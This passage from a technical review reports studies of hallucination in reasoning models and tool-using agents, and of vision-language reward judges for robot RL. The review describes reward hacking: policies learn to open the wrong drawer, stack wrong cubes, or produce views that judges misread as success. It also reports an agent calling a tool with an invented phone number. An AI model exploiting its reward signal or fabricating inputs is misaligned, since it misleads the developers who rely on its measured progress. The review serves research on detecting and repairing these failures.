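*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* reports that studies disagree about whether full post-training (SFT on worked reasoning, then RL) makes models hallucinate more. Li and Ng found that it did. Yao, Liu and colleagues found that factual accuracy improved in all four fully trained models they tested (*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, 2025). Most models trained with RL alone became less accurate. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost the most, falling from 45.4 to 15.5 percent on the trivia test TriviaQA. Models trained only by SFT on another model's reasoning also lost accuracy on average.

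Both teams compared DeepSeek-V3 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, as did Yin and colleagues, so the choice of models does not explain the disagreement.

| Test | Measure | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (Yao and colleagues) | Correct answers | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA (Yao and colleagues) | Correct answers | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| TruthfulQA (Li and Ng) | Truthful answers | 53.0% | 45.2% |
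| HaluEval-QA (Li and Ng) | Correct choices | 70.6% | 51.8% |
| No tool available (Yin and colleagues) | Hallucinations | 10.8% | 17.6% |
| Only a distractor (Yin and colleagues) | Hallucinations | 33.8% | 42.6% |

R1 did better on the two factual tests, which count only correct answers. A wrong answer and a refusal score the same on these tests, so a model can raise its score by recalling more or by guessing more. On the tool tests, any answer but a refusal is wrong. A model that reasons better and declines less would improve on the factual tests and get worse on the tool tests, so the two findings need not conflict.

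This does not explain the scores on HaluEval-QA, where the model chooses between two answers and guessing would score about 50 percent. Li and Ng report 29.6 percent for the reasoning model QwQ-32B and 11.6 percent for a small model trained on R1's outputs. Scores this far below chance suggest that something besides false beliefs lowered them, perhaps answers in a format that the scoring did not accept.

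Comparing finished models also cannot isolate the effect of RL, because V3 and R1 differ in their data and in several stages of training. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found no comparison in 58 sources that established that a single change, with everything else matched, improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability. They stress that the question remains open, so their finding does not show that RL is harmless. The SynTool experiment compares one model before and after one kind of training, but it measures invented tools, not factual accuracy.

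SFT can also introduce hallucinations without any RL. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on equal numbers of facts it already knew and facts that were new to it. As the model learned the new facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 points. When training contained only known facts, accuracy held steady. The drop came from interference between similar names. New facts about invented places with realistic names damaged what the model had learned about real places, while a million new facts about random codes did almost no harm. Adding a KL penalty that kept the model close to a lightly trained copy of itself reduced the drop to about 2 points while still letting the model learn the new facts. RL often includes a similar penalty, which may limit this kind of forgetting.

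Other errors probably come from pretraining. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models everyday questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Walking is tempting because the distance is short, but the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 questions of this type, error rates ranged from 3.6 percent for Gemini to 36.4 percent for DeepSeek. The researchers attribute such errors to associations common in pretraining data, though they did not examine that data or compare models before and after RL.

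### Newer agents and repairs

Yin and colleagues tried two ways to reduce tool hallucination in their trained agent. They first told it not to use tools it did not have, which made little difference. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to teach it to prefer admitting that a tool was missing over inventing one, and to prefer using the right tool over refusing when that tool was available. DPO reduced hallucination substantially, but the agent lost about half of the reward it had gained from RL. They conclude that there is a trade-off between reliability and capability.

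More recent results suggest that better training data can improve both. In *StateAlign*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) trained agents on about 30,000 tasks in which the right response varied. The agent might have to call a tool, ask the user for missing information, look something up, stop because the task was complete, or decline because no suitable tool existed. In two older datasets, the right response was a direct tool call in about 87 percent of the examples. Agents trained on such data get little practice at declining, like robots trained only on commands they can carry out.

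The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B. The second and third rows use a simple reward for getting one step right.

| Training | Multi-turn tool tasks | No tool available | Only a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 59.8% | 28.2% |
| GRPO, existing data | 47.2% | 63.3% | 37.2% |
| GRPO, varied tasks | 51.9% | 55.6% | 26.6% |
| Outcome reward over several steps, varied tasks | 53.0% | 62.2% | 30.3% |
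| StateAlign, varied tasks | 55.2% | 56.1% | 25.0% |

GRPO on existing data made the agent hallucinate more, and GRPO on the varied tasks made it hallucinate slightly less while improving its performance. The reward mattered too, because rewarding the outcome of several steps raised hallucination again on the same varied tasks. StateAlign brought it back down by scoring every word of the agent's output:

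$$r_t=\operatorname{clip}\big(\log\pi_0(y_t\mid h)-\log\pi_0(y_t\mid\tilde h),\,-1,\,1\big)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $y_t$ is the word, and $h$ is the actual situation. The paired situation $\tilde h$ calls for a different response, for example because a missing phone number is now available. Both situations include a description of the right response, which the agent never receives. A word gets a positive score if it fits the actual situation better than the paired one.

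This extra signal targets mismatches between a model's reasoning and its actions. When a task lacked a necessary value, the untrained Qwen3-8B noted that it was missing in 95 percent of its responses but requested it from the user in only 65 percent. In one case, the model reasoned that it should ask for a phone number, then called the tool with an invented one.

The improvements are small, and the trained agent still hallucinated in more than half of the no-tool cases. The rates also depend heavily on how a team runs the test. For the same untrained model and the same no-tool questions, Lu and colleagues measured a rate of 60 percent and Yin and colleagues measured about 5 percent, so only comparisons within a study are informative. Lu and colleagues trained only models with 4 to 14 billion weights, and the gains varied widely among them. StateAlign reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's no-tool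 rate from 72.6 to 15.7 percent.

Other developers add irrelevant tools during RL itself. In *ASTRA* (2026), agents trained with only the necessary tools performed worst. Adding irrelevant tools helped, especially when some closely resembled the right one and others did not.

Software can also catch invented tools, since it has the full list of real ones. *ToolRLA* (2026) lists the valid tools in every prompt, checks each name before running a call, and returns an error if the name is invalid so that the agent can correct the call. About 5 percent of its SFT examples show an agent recovering from such an error. Invented calls fell from about 8 percent after SFT to under 1 percent after GRPO, though the paper does not separate the effect of RL from that of the other measures. A name check cannot catch a call to a real tool that is wrong for the task, so the agent still has to learn when to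 decline.

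## Vision-language reward models that credit the wrong outcome

In most of the experiments so far, the reward came from a simulator or a known correct answer. A robot in a real kitchen has neither, so developers increasingly give a VLM a video of each attempt and use its score as the reward. Like GTR's corrector model, the VLM judge is used only in training. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how such a judge's errors affect a policy that contains no pretrained model. They used a robot arm instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training with a learned judge called Robometer raised the arm's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the share of attempts in which the arm opened the wrong drawer, by 10.9 points.

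### How a VLM scores a video

The judge receives the instruction, a series of video frames and a question, and its answer becomes the reward. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduced a scale on which 1 means that nothing relevant to the goal has changed by the end of the video, 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, and 5 means that the final state meets every requirement. In simulation, policies did nearly as well with a learned progress score of this kind as with the true reward, and much worse with a learned yes-or-no judgement.

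Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, use a yes-or-no question but let the developer decide how sure the judge has to be:

$$R(\tau)=\mathbf{1}\big[P(\text{yes}\mid\tau,\ell)>\alpha\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the video of the attempt and $\ell$ is the instruction. The reward is 1 if the VLM gives the word "yes" a probability above the threshold $\alpha$, and 0 otherwise.

Robometer, which Liang and others built on a VLM, takes eight frames and estimates the probability that the task has succeeded by the last frame. Luo and colleagues also got a continuous score from RoboReward-8B, the larger of Lee and colleagues' two reward models, by averaging its possible scores of 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gives each. For example, if the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.4 to a score of 5, the average is 4.4, or 0.85 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

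### Errors in scoring real robots

Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 to reason about robots and estimate their progress. Lee and colleagues report three of its errors on a real robot arm. They also asked the model to describe each video in detail.

| What the robot did | Score | The model's description |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to grasp the drawer's handle, and the drawer stayed closed | 5 of 5 | The fingers close around the handle and the arm drags the box |
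| Pulled the drawer open | 2 of 5 | The gripper reaches the handle, and the description ends there |
| Held a toy monkey above the towel it was meant to lie on | 5 of 5 | The gripper places the toy on the towel |

The model described the scene in the drawer videos accurately, down to the label on a can of green beans, but it got the events wrong, hallucinating a grasp and a placement. The descriptions came from a separate prompt and so may not explain the scores, though each one agrees with the score the model gave.

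Lee and colleagues then used three sources of reward to train a policy on two real tasks. The policy had learned from robot demonstrations and contained no VLM. Each figure comes from 20 attempts.

| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With 20 attempts, the gap between the person and RoboReward-8B could be chance, but the gap between the person and Gemini is too large to be chance. The ranking also matches the judges' accuracy on 2,831 test videos, where RoboReward-8B's scores were off by 0.67 levels on average and Gemini's by 0.91. In simulation, a judge's accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the success rate of the policy trained on its scores. Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out videos is a good guide to a judge's usefulness.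 They measured usefulness by success rate, which does not record what the robot does when it fails.

### The middle drawer and the upper drawer

Luo and colleagues recorded wrong-object failures in their simulated task. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. The upper drawer starts partly open, and a failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if that drawer opens by more than another 20 millimetres. They classified attempts using the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, so the count does not depend on any judge.

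The experiment used a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into movements, as the action head of $\pi_{0.5}$ does. It had learned this one task from demonstrations. PPO then trained all 252 million weights of its denoising network over 40 rounds of 126 attempts. Before RL, the policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. The table shows the changes after training, averaged over three to five runs per reward.

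| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 points | +11.1 points |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The completion signal measures how far the middle drawer has opened, as a share of the required distance. The runs differed only in the judge, so the judge caused the difference in results. After training with Robometer, the policy opened the wrong drawer almost as often as it succeeded (25 percent of attempts versus 27 percent). All five runs showed this effect, as did three more that the team trained on a second machine.

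These figures slightly understate the problem because an attempt that opens both drawers counts as a success. Across all attempts, training with Robometer raised the share that opened the upper drawer by 15.7 points, while training with the completion signal raised it by 5.0 points.

The extra wrong-object failures mostly replaced attempts that had achieved little, rather than successes. In a related experiment with a different starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared the same test attempts before and after Robometer training. Across five runs, 302 attempts that had achieved little became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes. A developer tracking only the success rate would have seen steady improvement.

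The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer sometimes, and RL strengthened this habit because the VLM reward model mistakenly credited it. The policy itself contained no VLM that could have caused the habit.

### The same policies on a physical robot

Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies, without further training, on a Franka arm with a real cabinet built to match the simulated one. Each row covers 120 attempts, and each row for a trained policy combines three training runs.

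| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| After RL with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| After RL with the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. Robometer's 6.7-point gain in success is less certain than its harm, and could be due to chance with this many attempts.

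### Why the judge looked accurate

A common measure of a judge is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect judge gets 1, and chance is 0.5. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, but it was only 0.539 when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures alone.

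Both figures can be right because the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all}}=\lambda A_{\text{wrong}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}}$$

$A_{\text{wrong}}$ compares successes with wrong-object failures, $A_{\text{other}}$ compares them with all other failures, and $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. Of the starting policy's 424 failures, 72 were of this kind and 352 were not, which gives

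$$0.170\times0.539+0.830\times0.914\approx0.850$$

Most failures are easy to recognise because the arm barely moves any drawer. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 recorded attempts with different instructions to test whether the named drawer affected the score. With an instruction to pick up a cup, the scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer did distinguish between types of task. With an instruction to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle one still scored higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.60. RoboReward-8B made the same error. OpenVLA-OFT likewise often performed its usual task when the instruction named a different object.

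The error may have carried over from pretraining, since Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which VLMs had trouble with spatial relations. But neither they nor Lee and colleagues tested the original VLMs on the same drawer videos, so later training on robot data could also be responsible.

### Which outcomes RL makes more common

The formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty explains why both outcomes rose together. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy, $\tau$ a complete attempt and $r(\tau)$ its score. The best policy $\pi$ maximises

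$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

For complete attempts, the formula is

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

To derive it, take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives $r=\beta\log(\pi_\beta/\pi_0)+\beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

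The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is $\pi_\beta$. Adding up all the attempts that end in outcome $c$ gives that outcome's new share:

$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

For an example, take the starting shares from the drawer task, invent a score for each outcome, and set the temperature $\beta$ to 0.5.

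| Outcome | Share before | Score | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Product | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.85 | 34% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.02 | 41% |

In this example, wrong-object failures nearly double even though the judge scores success highest, because it also scores these failures well above the average of 0.38. If it gave them 0.20, the same as other failures, their share would fall to 10 percent and success would reach 41 percent.

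When optimisation is weak (large $\beta$), an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts, and less common if it is below. On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts.

Under stronger optimisation, small errors in a reward model's scores can determine which outcome the policy mostly produces. At $\beta=0.02$, the policy in the example would succeed 94 percent of the time, because success has the highest score. If wrong-object failures scored 0.85 instead of 0.75, they would make up 91 percent of attempts at the same $\beta$. A similar shift occurred when Luo and colleagues froze the diffusion policy and trained only a small selector to choose among 24 fixed noise inputs. In two runs with GRPO and Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53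 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4.

The formula only approximates the main experiment, because PPO limits only the size of each update and can produce new behaviour as well as reweight the old. Luo and colleagues set $\beta$ to match the rise in reward they had measured, and calculated that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The average increases across the eight Robometer runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points, so the formula was right that both would rise but underestimated the increase in wrong-object failures.

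### A prediction made before training

The stacking task was a stricter test because Luo and colleagues wrote down their predictions first. The arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either nearly the same red or clearly blue. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. A wrong stack therefore replaced a correct one, so the relevant comparison was between its score and a correct stack's score, rather than the average attempt's.

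Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second of the two positions. When the near-red decoy was in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the rule predicted that training would make the policy worse.

| Position of the target, and decoy | Prediction for wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before → after |
|---|---|---|
| First, near-red decoy | Increase | 20% → 69% |
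| Second, near-red decoy | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First, near-red and blue decoys in training | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. The first two layouts differ only in that the cubes are swapped, yet the same reward model ruined the policy in one and removed its errors in the other, where success reached 88 percent. In the third layout, Robometer could easily distinguish the blue cube from the red one. The policy chose a single position for both decoys, so the clear signal from the blue cube also corrected its behaviour with the near-red one.

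This suggests a check before training, in which a developer runs the starting policy, sorts its attempts by outcome, scores them with the judge, and sees whether any bad outcome scores higher than the attempts it could replace. Luo and colleagues needed between 120 and 512 attempts for this, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, and they ran it before training in seven. It also flagged Robometer on videos of the real arm, where wrong-object failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 for all attempts. But it covers only the bad outcomes that someone has thought to label.

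### When only the predicted reward rises

Reward hacking means a policy earns high reward by exploiting an error in the reward instead of doing the task. The drawer policy is a mild case, because it also got better at the task. Some policies trained with other judges improved only in those judges' scores.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using a VLM to classify each attempt as a success or failure. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The VLM often classified an attempt as successful too early, for instance while the arm was still lifting the nut.

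In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied the problem across 40 tasks, in four simulated environments and on a real robot. Each robot started with random movements and learned only from the judge's scores. For each trained policy, they compared the highest progress the judge reported with the robot's actual progress. With GPT-5 or Gemini models as the judge, most failed policies had high reported progress but little actual progress. In some cases the judge counted a blocked view of an object as a lift, or a gripper near an object as a grasp, and the policies learned to produce such views.

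The team's own judge, SOLE-R1, mostly failed in the opposite way. It is an 8-billion-parameter VLM that describes what has changed between frames before it estimates progress. When a policy trained with SOLE-R1 failed, the judge usually reported low progress, which correctly reflected the failure but gave the robot too little to learn from. In a manual review of 100 attempts across all the methods, hallucinated success was the main error in 42 percent of GPT-5's failures and 9 percent of SOLE-R1's. SOLE-R1's most common error, at 34 percent, was missing a brief event such as the first contact with an object. Robots reached a success rate of at least 50 percent on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1, 7 with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini. Newer models have since replaced the versions of GPT and Gemini in this study.

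### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | What it needs | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Re-rendered scenes (Luo and colleagues) | A simulator | Rise in wrong-object failures cut from 10.9 to 1.9 points |
| Robometer multiplied by a success classifier (Luo and colleagues) | Several hundred labelled attempts | From the other starting policy, a rise of 3.8 points became a fall of 0.6 |
| Confidence threshold (Guo and colleagues) | Labelled attempts to fine-tune the judge | Part of a method that raised success by 39.2 points |
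| Tuned prompt (Gumbsch and colleagues) | 3 to 10 demonstrations | False positives cut from 26.1% to 0% on one task |
| Training for robotics (Lee and colleagues) | 45,000 scored examples | Average error cut from 0.89 to 0.67 levels |
| Training with written reasoning (Schroeder and colleagues) | 1.2 million reasoning examples from 41,000 videos, plus general data | 24 of 40 tasks learned |

After each attempt, Luo and colleagues used the simulator to return every object not named in the instruction to its starting position. They then rendered the eight frames again and scored them with the same Robometer. For example, if the arm had opened only the upper drawer and the instruction had not named it, the new frames showed no drawer opening. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes hardly changed.

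Policies trained on this reward did as well as those trained on the completion signal, and their success rate was 14.1 points higher than before RL. On the physical robot, they opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of attempts. On the stacking layout where Robometer had been so harmful, they stopped building wrong stacks, and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. Re-rendering the frames without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

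A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the arm had also nudged another drawer. Training with this rule reduced the number of successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. The re-rendered reward avoids this problem by ignoring the movement of unnamed objects, so it cannot discourage a robot from knocking over a vase on the way to the drawer. It also requires a simulator during training, although the finished policy does not.

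A higher confidence threshold filters out failures that the judge is unsure about. Guo and colleagues used a threshold to select videos for a VLA to imitate, including some generated by a world model. They first fine-tuned the judge on real attempts because the original VLM was not accurate enough. The whole method gained 39.2 points, 11.6 of them from the generated videos, but neither figure isolates the threshold's effect.

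The drawer results suggest that a threshold would not filter out wrong-object failures. Robometer's published recipe ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In 4,464 drawer attempts from the experiments with the small selector, 89 percent of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with 73 percent of successes and 2 percent of other failures. If those rates applied to the original starting policy, the attempts above the threshold would be about 48 percent successes, 48 percent wrong-object failures and 4 percent other failures. A policy trained to imitate those attempts would learn to use the wrong object as much as the right one.

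**Tuned prompts.** Demo2Reward, the method of Gumbsch and colleagues, leaves the judge's weights alone and rewrites its instruction. It cuts each demonstration into clips that end at successive moments, so that most clips stop before the task is complete. A second VLM receives the current instruction and examples of the judge's mistakes, and proposes a new wording. The method keeps the new wording if it improves

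$$\text{TNR}+0.01\times\text{TPR}$$

TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. On a can-moving task, tuning raised TNR from 73.9 to 100 percent but lowered TPR from 100 to 68.8 percent. The objective rose from 0.749 to 1.007. Because a judge that always answered "no" would score 1.000, the search can easily end in a useless instruction, so Gumbsch and colleagues repeat it from several starting points.

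Missing nearly a third of true successes can be worthwhile when successes are rare. Suppose a policy succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts and the judge makes errors at the rates above. With the original instruction, only 17 percent of rewarded attempts would be real successes. With the tuned instruction, all of them would be, but only 3.4 percent of attempts would be rewarded. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 episodes was about 20 percentage points higher with the tuned instruction than with the original, and about as high as with a hand-made reward.

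Some of the tuned instructions were false. One called a blue stick red, apparently because the VLM's view of the scene made that wording work better. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the prompts may not suit scenes that look different from the demonstrations. The clips all come from successful demonstrations, so they can teach the judge not to report success too early, but none shows a robot completing the action on the wrong object.

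**Training for robotics.** Public robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures to train their judge. They paired successful videos with instructions the robot had not carried out, and cut other videos short. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller judge rose from 0.85 to 1.45 levels. Schroeder and colleagues made failures by adding random actions to simulated demonstrations and reversing parts of real videos. When they left out the simulated failures, their judge became much easier to exploit.

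RoboReward-8B still rewarded opening the wrong drawer, possibly because of how Lee and colleagues had a language model write the false instructions. For instructions that deserved a score of 3 or 4, they told the language model to keep the same target object and not switch to another of its kind. For a score of 1, their example was a robot handling a completely different object. RoboReward-8B may therefore have been trained on few examples of the right action on a neighbouring drawer. Luo and colleagues recommend adding such examples.

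SOLE-R1 may already do better on this point. In recordings of SmolVLA, it reliably distinguished grasps of the correct object from grasps of the wrong one. Schroeder and colleagues also used its scores to steer a pretrained VLA towards a particular goal in a cluttered scene where the instruction was ambiguous. Success rose from 2 percent to a median of 12 percent, while rewarding only success produced no improvement.
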